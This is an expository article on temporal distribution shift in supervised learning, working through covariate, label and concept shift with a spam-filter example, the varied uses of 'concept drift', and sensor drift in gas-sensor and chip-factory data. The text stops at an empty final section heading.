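# Temporal distribution shift in supervised learning: how data change over time, and how this differs from domain shift

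## Supervised learning and the assumption that the data stay the same

Temporal distribution shift is change over time in the data that a machine-learning model works on. In supervised learning, a model learns from past examples that come with the right answers, then predicts the answers for new cases. Email services catch spam this way, and hospitals screen X-rays. Every such model is used later than the period it learned from, and by then spammers may have changed their wording or the hospital may have bought a new scanner. Sometimes these changes do no harm, but sometimes a model that passed all its tests stops working. The explanation starts with the standard theory of supervised learning, which assumes that the data stay the same.

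### Risk, and how a model learns from examples

An example has an input $X$, such as the text of an email, and a label $Y$, such as spam or legitimate. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of the two. In a made-up stream of mail, a certain word appears in 30% of emails. Spam makes up 80% of the emails with the word and 10% of those without it. These three numbers determine the joint distribution. Of all mail, 24% is spam with the word, 6% is legitimate mail with the word, 7% is spam without it and 63% is legitimate mail without it. Spam therefore makes up 31% of all mail.

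A model is a function $f$ that turns an input into a prediction. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity to minimize is the average loss over the entire distribution, which statisticians call the risk:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

With this loss the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it for a real mail stream, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner has is $n$ past examples, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the function with the smallest average loss on those:

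$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Most ordinary training is some version of ERM. If a filter uses only the presence or absence of the one word, there are four possible rules. Flagging every email is wrong on 69% of emails, and flagging none is wrong on 31%. Flagging only the emails that contain the word is wrong on 13% (a fifth of the 30% that contain it, plus a tenth of the 70% that do not), and the reverse rule is wrong on the other 87%. Given a reasonable number of past emails, ERM will select the rule that flags emails containing the word.

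*Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) explains why a low average loss on past examples can indicate a low risk. It assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a distribution $P(x)$ that is "fixed but unknown", and that a supervisor labels each one according to a conditional distribution $P(y\mid x)$ that is also fixed. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (iid). Under this assumption, the average loss of any single function approaches its risk as the number of examples grows. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) needs a stronger guarantee because it picks its function after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will fit by luck. Vapnik therefore bounds the gap between average loss and risk for all the candidates at once. The bound tightens as the number of examples grows relative to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible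 the set of candidates is.

These bounds hold for any distribution $P$, but only if $P$ stays the same during training and afterwards.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Practitioners usually set aside part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error rate on the held-out part, rather than rely on such bounds. Because training didn't use the held-out examples, this error rate is an unbiased estimate of the risk. The word filter's measured error will usually be within about two percentage points of 13% with 1,000 held-out emails, and within about 0.2 points with 100,000.

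The held-out error rate estimates the model's risk under $P$, the distribution that supplied the held-out emails. If next year's mail follows a different distribution $Q$, the relevant error rate is the one under $Q$, and testing on more old mail only makes the estimate for last year more precise. Using held-out accuracy to predict later accuracy therefore assumes that $Q=P$. Without this assumption, the two accuracies may still agree, but only by chance. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) identify reliance on this assumption as the reason a model can do well in standard held-out evaluation but fail on future data.

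This failure can also lead to a poor choice of model. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted a straight line to a curve, with 150 training inputs clustered around 1 and test inputs clustered around 2. A tuning parameter controlled how much weight the fit gave to training points in the test region. They set it by cross-validation, which repeats the held-out procedure on several splits of the training data. Over 1,000 runs, the mean test error was 0.356, compared with 0.069 for the best available setting of the parameter. Ordinary cross-validation had preferred lines that fit well around 1, but most test inputs were around 2. Weighting each held-out error by how much more common its input was in the test distribution than in the training distribution reduced the mean test error to 0.077. This method requires knowing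 or estimating where the test inputs will lie.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In each of the usual kinds of shift, one factor changes and another stays fixed. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input requires a different prediction. The table gives an example of each for the mail stream, where the filter still flags the word.

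| | Emails with the word | Spam among them | Spam among the rest | Spam overall | Error of the old filter | Error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 13% | 13% |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% | 16% | 16% |
| Label shift | 44% | 91% | 21% | 52% | 16% | 16% |
| Concept shift | 30% | 30% | 10% | 16% | 28% | 16% |

As an example of covariate shift, suppose that the word becomes fashionable and its share of emails doubles to 60%, while an email with the word is exactly as likely to be spam as before. The error rises to 16% because one in five emails with the word goes against the filter's rule, compared with one in ten of the others, and there are now more emails with the word. The filter's rule still works as well as before on each kind of email. Amos Storkey gives a medical example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in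 Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts the risk of lung cancer from a person's smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but the risk for a given habit stays the same.

Label shift uses the other factorization. In the training period the word appeared in 77% of spam and 9% of legitimate mail. Suppose these rates hold but spammers send more, so that spam rises from 31% to 52% of the mail. The filter misses 23% of spam and wrongly flags only 9% of legitimate mail, so its error rate rises with the share of spam and again comes to about 16%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The X-ray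 of a pneumonia patient looks the same in both months, but far more patients have pneumonia in January.

Concept shift raises the filter's error rate the most in this example. Perhaps the word is now the name of a popular product, and only 30% of the emails that contain it are spam. The word still appears in 30% of all emails. The filter now misclassifies 28% of all emails, more than twice its old rate, because it still flags those that contain the word, and most of them are legitimate.

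The three definitions overlap more than their names suggest. In the label-shift row, the chance that an email with the word is spam rose from 80% to 91%, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changed too. Lipton and his coauthors make the same observation about coughs, which are much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. Label shift as defined therefore usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$, and it differs from the other shifts in that $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate the types by causal direction. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label, as when a card user's behavior determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Causal direction is a decent guide to which factor is likely to stay the same,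 though for spam one could argue for either direction.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for label shift, and Moreno-Torres and his coauthors found an earlier paper that defines covariate shift as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which the usual definition holds fixed. "Concept drift" also has a complicated history, which is better discussed with the definition of temporal shift.

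Real changes do not always fit one category either. Holzinger and Colletti write that the three shifts seldom occur alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought that changes in both factors at once were rarer, and considered them impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyzes an intermediate case, in which the ratio of an example's new probability to its old one is a function of the input times a function of the label. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form, but the concept shift in the table does not, because it changes the odds of spam only for emails with the word.

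### What new data can reveal, and when retraining helps

New emails arrive without labels. Someone who watches only the inputs can see how often the word occurs, and that is less informative than one would hope. In the label-shift row the filter flags 44% of the new mail. Lipton and his coauthors turn such a figure into an estimate of the new spam rate $q$. If the filter still catches 77.4% of spam and still flags 8.7% of legitimate mail, then

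$$0.774\,q+0.087\,(1-q)=0.444$$

and $q$ is 52%, which is correct. Now suppose that someone sees the same 44% and assumes covariate shift. The old conditionals then give $0.444\times 0.8+0.556\times 0.1$, or 41% spam. Both stories fit the unlabeled mail perfectly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for the setting it studies, where data alone cannot tell label shift from covariate shift. Concept shift can be worse still. In the table it leaves the inputs exactly as they were, so a monitor that watches the word's frequency would report no change while the error doubled. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* takes this to its limit: if every cat became a dog overnight and every dog a cat, with the pictures unchanged, no learner without new labels could notice. Some assumption about what stays fixed has to come from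 outside the data.

With fresh labels, the obvious remedy is to retrain, and the last column of the table gives the error that retraining could reach. After the concept shift, retraining could cut the error from 28% to 16%, because the best rule is now to flag nothing. After the covariate shift it gains nothing, because the best prediction for an input depends only on $P(Y\mid X)$, which hasn't changed. A new filter would learn the same rule and make the same mistakes. (Moreno-Torres and his coauthors illustrate covariate shift with a picture in which the optimal boundary moves. But one class of points has also moved, which changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so the example isn't covariate shift by their own definition.) After the label shift, the best rule is still to flag mail containing the word, and would remain so until spam passed about 80% of all mail, when flagging everything becomes better. But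 a filter that reports probabilities would need correcting, because it would give 80% where 91% is right.

Covariate shift leaves the word filter with nothing to relearn because the filter can represent the best rule exactly. A model that cannot do so may need refitting. The straight line of Sugiyama and colleagues could not represent the curve, so the line that fit best around 1 fit poorly around 2, and refitting it with more weight on the test region helped. Storkey objects that this is a computational gain more than a reason to model the data differently, because a model rich enough to fit the whole curve would have needed no such adjustment. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often real models are rich enough. Sugiyama and his coauthors expect that in practice models fall short to some extent, which seems the safer assumption. Even a very flexible model needs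 training examples of the relevant inputs. If a kind of email never occurred in the training period, reweighting old mail cannot show how to label it.

### Domains

Much of the research on distribution shift compares places or sources of data rather than time periods. A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, country or camera, with its own joint distribution. Domain shift is a difference in distribution between the domains that supplied the training data and the domain where the model is used, though Storkey uses the term more narrowly, for a change in how the inputs are measured. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines domain generalization as training on one or several domains so that the model makes as few errors as possible on a domain it has never seen. No data from that domain are available in advance, not even unlabeled inputs. *In Search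 of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that there is therefore no held-out set that matches the test data, and that a method has to assume that something stays the same across domains.

A model trained on past data and used on future data is in much the same position. Wong (2022), in the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, treats change over time as a property that covariate, label and concept shift can each have, rather than as a fourth kind of shift. For example, the mail stream could have undergone any of the shifts in the table from one year to the next.

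## What counts as temporal distribution shift

Since any of these shifts can happen over time, the usual definition of temporal distribution shift relies on dates instead. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, divide time into timestamps $1,\dots,T$, such as years, and give each timestamp $t$ its own joint distribution $P_t(X,Y)$. (Wild-Time is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, built from dated material such as school portraits and news headlines.) The training and test distributions are weighted mixtures of the $P_t$:

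$$P^{tr}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{tr}_t P_t,\qquad P^{ts}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{ts}_t P_t$$

Suppose a spam filter is trained on equal amounts of mail from 2023 and 2024, then tested on mail from 2025. The training weights for the three years are ½, ½ and 0, and the test weights are 0, 0 and 1. For the training and test mixtures to differ, the weights must differ and the mail must have changed. If we instead shuffled all three years together and split them at random, the training and test sets would have the same weights and therefore the same distribution, however much the mail had changed.

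Neighboring timestamps may have the same distribution. If the word that the filter relies on becomes a product name on New Year's Day 2025, and nothing else changes, then $P_{2023}=P_{2024}\neq P_{2025}$. Yao and colleagues do not require the distribution to change from one timestamp to the next, which is why they distinguish timestamps from domains.

The date must be associated with the change but need not cause it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, express this in terms of the date $T$ of a randomly chosen example. The data change over time exactly when the example and $T$ are statistically dependent, meaning that the date gives some information about the example. In concept shift, the label depends on the date even when the input is known (the survey prints "independence" here, evidently by mistake). For example, an email containing a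 certain word might have an 80% chance of being spam if it dates from 2024, but 30% if it dates from 2025.

### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring change

The sequence $P_1,P_2,\dots$ can move in several ways. Take a thermometer that is accurate at first and ends up reading two degrees too high. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call the change abrupt if someone replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental if the sensor slowly wears out. In gradual change, the old and new distributions alternate, and the new one becomes more and more common. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give the example of engineers who switch back and forth between an old sensor and its replacement while they test the new one. They write this pattern as

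$$P_t=(1-f_t)\,P_{\text{old}}+f_t\,P_{\text{new}}$$

where $f_t$ rises from 0 to 1.

Halfway through, the average reading is one degree too high in both the gradual and the incremental case. In the gradual case, half the readings are accurate and half are two degrees off, while in the incremental case every reading is off by one. At that point, a model that corrects for either the old or the new sensor would be right on half the readings in the gradual case and on none in the incremental case. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), the first few examples from a new source are easy to mistake for noise, while the steps of an incremental change are so small that they show only over a longer period.

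Usage of "gradual" also varies. Webb and colleagues call the alternating pattern "probabilistic" and use "gradual" for any change that stays below a set amount within a set time. For Yao and colleagues, a dataset changes gradually if performance declines bit by bit from one period to the next. There is also no natural boundary between abrupt and slow change, and Webb and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures speed by the number of examples that arrive before the new distribution is established, so a one-hour stock market crash could be abrupt in clock time but slow by this measure if many trades occur during it.

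In recurring change, an earlier distribution comes back. Its return may be regular, as with seasons, or unpredictable, as with fashions, so *Learning under Concept Drift* separates recurrence from seasonality. Webb and colleagues measure a change by its magnitude, which is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and by its path length, which is the sum of the small distances in between. Over a full cycle of identical seasons, the magnitude is zero, although the path may be long.

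### The uses of "concept drift"

Researchers who study data streams, where examples arrive one after another, usually call change over time "concept drift", but they disagree about what has to change. Gama and colleagues begin their survey by describing concept drift as a change in the relation between input and target, but their formal definition covers any change in the joint distribution between two points in time. They call a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ "real" concept drift and add in a footnote that other kinds are concept drift too. Webb and colleagues also define a concept as the joint distribution. Under this definition, concept drift is the same as temporal distribution shift.

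Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use concept drift as the broader term, for any change in $P(X,Y)$ that affects a model's predictions "over time or across contexts", and reserve temporal distribution shift for changes due to time. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) also uses concept drift broadly, to include differences between locations. Holzinger and Colletti use it more narrowly, for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, and list it with covariate shift and label shift as a form of temporal distribution shift.

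These differences affect what a paper's results apply to. If the word in the mail stream becomes more common but keeps its meaning, Gama and colleagues count the change as concept drift, while Holzinger and Colletti do not. A difference in patients between two hospitals in the same month is concept drift under the definition in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, but not under a definition that compares two points in time.

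Related terms are no more reliable. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. It also lists one of them, "concept shift", as a name for abrupt change. Gama and colleagues use another, "population drift", for a change in the population that future examples come from. It is safest to check the formula to see which change a term refers to.

### Chance, hidden groups and cycles

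Suppose the word appears in 28% of 1,000 emails from March and in 31% of 1,000 emails from April. This three-point gap is poor evidence of a shift. If the true rate were 30% in both months, samples of this size would differ by up to four percentage points about 95% of the time. With 100,000 emails a month, chance would usually account for only 0.4 points, and the same gap would be convincing. The definition concerns the distributions $P_t$, but *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that we observe these only indirectly, through samples.

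Whether drift is visible depends on how often someone samples as well as how much. Hinder and colleagues note that two samples from the same source over the same period can differ in whether they show drift if one is more frequent than the other. An online shop may have different customers by day and by night, but an analyst who looks only at noon will see no change. Webb and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a very short episode, or "blip", is drift at all, and mention Cyber Monday, a single day of heavy discounts. Such a blip is clearly drift if the timestamps are days, but it is averaged out if they are months.

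In a harder case, the data within each of two groups stay the same, but the groups' proportions change. Suppose 80% of the mail goes to private accounts and 20% to company accounts, and the word is equally common in both. In private accounts, 95% of emails with the word are spam. In company accounts, where people use the word in their work, only 20% are. Overall, 80% of emails with the word are spam, as in the original mail stream. Then the service gains business customers until 80% of the mail goes to company accounts, and the overall figure falls to 35%.

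Someone who records only the word and the label will find a concept shift. The old filter's error rate rises from 13% to 26.5% (with spam still at 10% of emails without the word), and retraining would reduce it to 17.5%. Someone who also records the account type will find a covariate shift, because the chance of spam for a given word and account type has not changed. A filter that also uses account type would flag the word only in private accounts. Its error rate would rise from 9.4% to 12.1%, and retraining would not lower it.

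Both descriptions are correct, and both describe a temporal distribution shift because $P_t$ changes in each. The type of shift depends on which variables the data include. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a medical example in which severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the recovery rate among treated patients may change even though the treatment works as before for patients of a given severity. Without data on severity, we cannot establish that the treatment's effect is unchanged. According to Gama and colleagues, "virtual drift" originally meant something similar, an apparent change caused by incomplete data. The method in *Extracting Hidden Context* is meant to compensate for the missing variable by grouping past data into contexts within which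 the concept is stable.

The length of observation matters similarly. If a place's average temperature follows a smooth yearly cycle from 0 °C in January to 20 °C in July, six months of records that begin in January show steady warming, and a straight line through the two endpoints predicts 40 °C for the following January. Those six months of records are not enough to distinguish a cycle from a lasting trend, which requires records from other years or knowledge of astronomy.

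$P_t$ can change over time even when the training and test mixtures are the same. Under the yearly cycle, a model trained from October to March and used from April to September faces a large shift. If it is trained on one full year and used through the next, each month has the same weight in both mixtures, so $P^{tr}=P^{ts}$. But $P_t$ still changes during each year, and the model may do worse in some months than in others.

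### The date as an input

Adding the date to the model's inputs seems to eliminate concept shift. With the input written as $X'=(X,t)$, the conditional distribution $P(Y\mid X,t)$ is a single function, which equals 80% for an email with the word in 2024 and 30% for one in 2025. Only the inputs have changed, from dates in 2024 to dates in 2025, so by the definitions this is covariate shift. In the terms of Hinder and colleagues, the label cannot depend any further on the date once the date is a known input.

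$P(Y\mid X,t)$ is another way of writing the family $P_t(Y\mid X)$, so one can call it fixed for any data stream, however erratic. Calling it fixed therefore gives no information about a particular stream.

The practical difficulty also remains, because no training set covers a future date. Mail from 2024 gives the function's value for 2024 but not for 2025, so the learner has to assume something about how the function continues, for instance that a trend will persist.

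Adding the calendar month as an input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. If people's use of a word is seasonal, a model can learn what the word means this July from last July's mail. $P(Y\mid X,\text{month})$ is then fixed, and the new inputs resemble ones in the training data. The claim that it is fixed could be false, but two or three years of data would be enough to test it. A finding that data have or have not shifted is therefore incomplete without a list of the recorded variables and the period of observation.

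### When a shift does harm

A shift in the data may or may not hurt a model. Yao and colleagues wanted datasets on which performance falls both substantially and gradually, and they published results for two that they rejected. For each dataset, they compared two models on data from the later periods. They trained one only on earlier periods, as in a time split, and the other on a "mixed split" with data from all periods. If the second model does much better, the lack of recent data was hurting the first.

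The task in the precipitation dataset is to predict which of nine classes of precipitation a case belongs to from 123 weather measurements. The time-split model trained on data from October 2018 to April 2019 and classified 46.1% of cases from May to August correctly. The mixed-split model reached 47.6%. The weather had changed with the seasons, but training on examples from the later months raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

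One plausible explanation is that the same atmospheric conditions produce the same rain in any season, so the shift was mostly in the inputs. Yao and colleagues did not separate covariate shift from concept shift, so their results cannot confirm this. The locations also span the planet, so the training data probably included summer weather from the southern hemisphere. The network saw at most 640,000 of its 4.9 million training examples, in 5,000 training steps of 128 examples each. A network that learned more from its data might have gained more from the recent months. The result therefore shows only that a seasonal shift can leave a particular model almost unharmed.

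The second dataset concerns drug discovery, where the task is to predict how strongly a candidate drug binds to a target protein. Performance is measured by the correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The time-split model, trained on data from 2013 to 2016, had an average correlation of 0.357 on data from 2017 to 2020, compared with 0.724 for the mixed split. The correlation dropped suddenly in 2017, and Yao and colleagues left the dataset out because the change was not gradual. They mention that new proteins and new classes of compounds appear over time, but they do not attribute the 2017 drop to either.

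The size of this gap is uncertain because the mixed model may have trained on some of its own test cases. The test set contains every example from the later years, including the portion available for training, and the description of the mixed split does not rule out an overlap. If there was one, 0.724 is too high. However, the year-by-year results also show the sudden fall, so there is little doubt that the shift did harm.

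The precipitation data count as drifting if any change in $P_t$ is enough. Under the definition of Iovine and colleagues, which requires an effect on a model's predictions, they barely count, and the answer could differ for another model. It seems better to keep harm out of the definition. Hinder and colleagues also warn that the connection between drift and a model's loss is loose and depends heavily on the type of model. The Wild-Time datasets cannot be used to estimate how often the passage of time does harm, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets in which it does.

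### The difference from time-series forecasting

The weather is also a standard subject of time-series forecasting, which is a different task. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, define a forecaster as a function that takes the last $L$ values of a series and predicts the next $H$. With $L=168$ and $H=24$, it predicts the next day's hourly electricity use from the past week's. The forecaster's inputs are past values of the target, whereas a spam filter's input is one email, without the labels of earlier emails.

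Some shifts are therefore visible in a forecasting model's input. If electricity use has grown since training, last week's figures already reflect the higher level. The method that Berthelier and colleagues examine uses this by subtracting the input window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before forecasting, then reversing both steps on the forecast. On electricity data from new dates and new users, this reduced the mean squared error to 0.59, from 23.55 with a single mean and standard deviation for the whole training set. It made forecasts of road traffic slightly worse. The word filter cannot adjust in this way, because an email containing the word does not show how many similar emails have recently been spam.

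Temporal distribution shift can still affect forecasting models. Berthelier and colleagues describe cases where similar input windows lead to different continuations at different times. This is concept shift with windows as the inputs, and their method does not correct it.

Temporal shift can occur even in a stationary process, one whose distribution is the same at every moment, so it can't be defined as a lack of stationarity. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives an example in which the inputs always follow the same distribution, but the rule that labels them is redrawn at random every $N$ steps. The process is stationary because, averaged over all possible draws, the distribution is the same at every moment. But in any actual run, the rule changes every $N$ steps, and a model trained under an earlier rule makes errors. $P_t$ therefore has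 to mean the distribution under the rule in force at time $t$, rather than an average over possible rules.

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues against a sharp separation between the two fields. If the labeling rule changes incrementally, its coefficients at successive moments form a time series, and each value depends on those before it. But the learner never observes the coefficients. It receives inputs and labels, which can be independent from one example to the next as long as the rule stays the same.

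## Changes in measurement: sensor drift, new equipment and new record-keeping

A thermometer that slowly comes to read two degrees too high changes the data even if the weather stays the same. A simple model of such a sensor is

$$x=a_t\,s+b_t$$

where $s$ is the true quantity and $x$ is the reading at time $t$. The gain $a_t$ is how much the reading rises when $s$ rises by one unit, and the offset $b_t$ is what the sensor reads when $s$ is zero. The learner sees only $x$.

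Suppose a model uses a sensor's readings to tell two gases apart. Gas A gives $s=1$ and gas B gives $s=2$. The new sensor has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0, so a cutoff of 1.5 separates them perfectly. The offset then grows by 0.1 a month. After five months, the reading for gas A reaches the cutoff, and from then on the model classifies both gases as gas B. After ten months, the reading for gas A is 2, the same as the reading for gas B when the sensor was new.

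The drift $b_t$ changes $P(Y\mid X)$ but not $P(Y\mid S)$. A reading of 2 used to mean gas B and now means gas A, while a true value of 1 still means gas A. This is a concept shift, even though the gases have not changed. If $b_t$ were known, subtracting it from the readings would remove the shift.

### What subtracting a baseline corrects

Engineers often estimate $b_t$ by taking a reading in clean air, where $s=0$, just before each measurement. That reading equals the offset, so subtracting it from the measurement leaves $a_t s$. This corrects an offset of any size, but not changes in the gain. If the gain falls by 0.05 a month, the reading for gas B falls to the cutoff of 1.5 after five months.

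Subtracting the baseline can even make classification worse. Suppose the offset rises and the gain falls at the same time, at these rates. After five months the raw readings are 1.25 for gas A and 2 for gas B, and the old cutoff still works because the two errors partly cancel. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.75 and 1.5, which puts gas B exactly on the cutoff. Recovering both $a_t$ and $b_t$ requires a second reference point, such as a gas at a known concentration. The offset must also stay constant between the clean-air reading and the measurement.

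### Why gas sensors drift

Metal-oxide gas sensors are cheap and widely used, but they are notorious for drift. Each has a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes when gases react on its surface. *Self-Test Procedures for Gas Sensors Embedded in Microreactor Systems* describes two slow processes long known to engineers, drift in the baseline resistance and poisoning, which makes the surface less and less accessible to reactive gases. In the equation, baseline drift changes the offset and poisoning presumably lowers the gain. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) attribute most drift to poisoning, in which contaminants or gases from earlier measurements bind to the surface, and to aging, in which the surface itself reorganizes.

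Temperature and humidity also affect the readings strongly, as *Correction Model for Metal Oxide Sensor Drift* notes, but a dry week can reverse the effect of a damp one. Humidity can change a reading more than the gas being measured does. *Reducing Humidity Response of Gas Sensors for Medical Applications* cites a manufacturer's data sheet for a methane sensor whose response is about 40% to 100 parts per million of methane, a level that industrial safety systems have to detect, and about 80% to a rise in relative humidity from 35% to 100%. Recording the humidity would allow a model to use it as an input, much as adding the calendar month did for words with a seasonal meaning.

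Experts disagree about how well the remaining drift can be corrected. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* says that drift is usually systematic, so data processing can correct it. It also says that drift appears mainly over months or longer, because manufacturers age the sensors in advance to remove short-term drift. Dennler and colleagues call drift unpredictable and found considerable drift within single recordings of about four minutes.

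### The wind-tunnel dataset

Those recordings come from a dataset that Alexander Vergara and colleagues published in 2013. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. At least 17 publications used the data to test gas classification methods.

Dennler and colleagues took the recording times from the file names and found that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, although the published description could be read as implying that they chose the gas at random for each recording. They had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. The sensors' baselines drifted over the same period, so each gas had its own typical baseline.

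In the two-gas example, suppose someone records gas A only in the first month, when the offset is 0, and gas B only five months later, when it is 0.5. Before any gas flows, $s$ is 0 in every recording, but the sensor reads 0 in the gas A recordings and 0.5 in the gas B recordings. A cutoff of 0.25 therefore assigns every recording to the correct gas, even though the tunnel contains no gas yet.

To find out whether this happened in the real data, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the readings of one sensor board. They trained on a random 80% of the recordings, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. From the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas was released, the classifier identified the right gas 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. From second 40, when the gas had presumably reached the sensors, accuracy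 was 100%.

They then subtracted each recording's initial reading. Accuracy in the first tenth of a second necessarily fell to chance, but by second 5 it was clearly above chance again. The sensors kept drifting during each recording, in ways that also differed between batches. Accuracy reached about 80% at second 35, but that figure is harder to interpret because the gas had been flowing for 15 seconds and some of it may have reached the sensors. The result at second 5 does not have this problem, since the gas was not yet flowing.

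Finally, Dennler and colleagues looked for the part of the data least affected by drift. They kept three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), dropped the sensor that drifted most, and switched to a board with less drift. On the raw readings, accuracy was about 75% before the gas was released and hardly rose afterwards, so exposure to the gas contributed little to it. With the baseline subtracted, accuracy stayed slightly above the chance level of 33% until the release, then climbed to just over 60%, as it should in a sound experiment.

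The fall from 100% to about 60% may have causes other than drift. The chosen board sat to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas, which makes recognition harder. But three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. These data are not enough to determine the true accuracy for all ten gases, and the near-perfect scores on the full dataset are poor evidence of it.

Drift can therefore raise a test score as well as lower it. The score goes up when the label is correlated with the time of recording and the test recordings come from the same sessions as the training recordings, which a random split ensures. The model fails once that correlation is gone. In the two-gas example, the cutoff of 0.25 correctly classifies every held-out recording from the two sessions. A month after the second session, the offset is 0.6 and the model classifies every recording as gas B.

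### A dispute over one of the affected studies

One paper that used the dataset, by Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland (2020), presented a network modeled on the mammalian olfactory bulb. The network learned ten gases from one sample each and recognized the same samples after the researchers corrupted them with artificial noise. In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) repeated the test for toluene with readings from second 15, before the gas was released, and the network "recognized" toluene just as well. When they trained the network on one recording of a gas and tested it on corrupted samples from another recording of the same gas, it failed to recognize the gas.

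In *Reply to: Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation*, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accept that drift changed the readings at least as much as the differences between gases did. They argue that this does not affect their findings, because their network had to restore a stored pattern from a corrupted copy, a task that does not involve drift between recordings. They attribute the failure on new recordings to turbulence, which exposes each sensor to a different concentration every time.

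Both points seem right, and together they limit what the 2020 result shows. A network can restore stored patterns whether the patterns reflect gases or sensor age. Its success is therefore evidence that it can remove noise, but leaves open whether it can recognize a smell on another occasion.

### Wear and maintenance in chip factories

Chip factories have a similar problem with the machines that process silicon wafers. Measuring a finished wafer is slow and expensive, so factories measure only some of them and use virtual metrology for the rest, estimating their measurements from the machines' sensor readings, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how aging equipment makes the data drift gradually, while maintenance and process adjustments make them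 change abruptly.

Choi and colleagues used two datasets from an etching process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers, and put the wafers in chronological order. They trained on the first 25%, used the next 15% for tuning and a first test, and kept the last 60% for a blind test. In the smaller dataset, the target value jumps, and an ordinary linear model's typical error (root mean squared error) rose from 0.17 in the first test to 1.30 in the blind test. In the larger dataset, the target value changes more gradually in the case they plot, and the linear model's error was already 1.09 in the first test and rose only to 1.14 in the blind test.

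Their own method, GRAPE, keeps a fixed linear model and adds two corrections, both updated after every wafer. One adjusts the weights of sensor features that are prone to shift. The other adds a running average of recent errors, tracked separately for each machine and processing chamber. GRAPE's blind-test error was 0.21 on the smaller dataset and 0.80 on the larger one. Without the running average, the error rose to 1.23 and 1.13, close to the ordinary linear model's. Much of the error caused by the shift was thus roughly constant and could be corrected with a moving offset, like $b_t$ in the gas example.

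Unlike the gases, the wafers may also have changed. A worn machine can etch a different shape as well as give different readings, and we cannot tell from the errors alone which happened. Choi and colleagues describe the shifts in their data as covariate shift and label shift. The constant error suggests that $P(Y\mid X)$ changed too, although a linear model that extrapolates badly to new inputs could produce a similar error.

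The experiment also assumes that each wafer's true measurement arrives before the next prediction. Factories use virtual metrology because measurements are late or missing, so in practice the corrections would probably lag further behind, especially after a jump.

### New equipment and old thresholds

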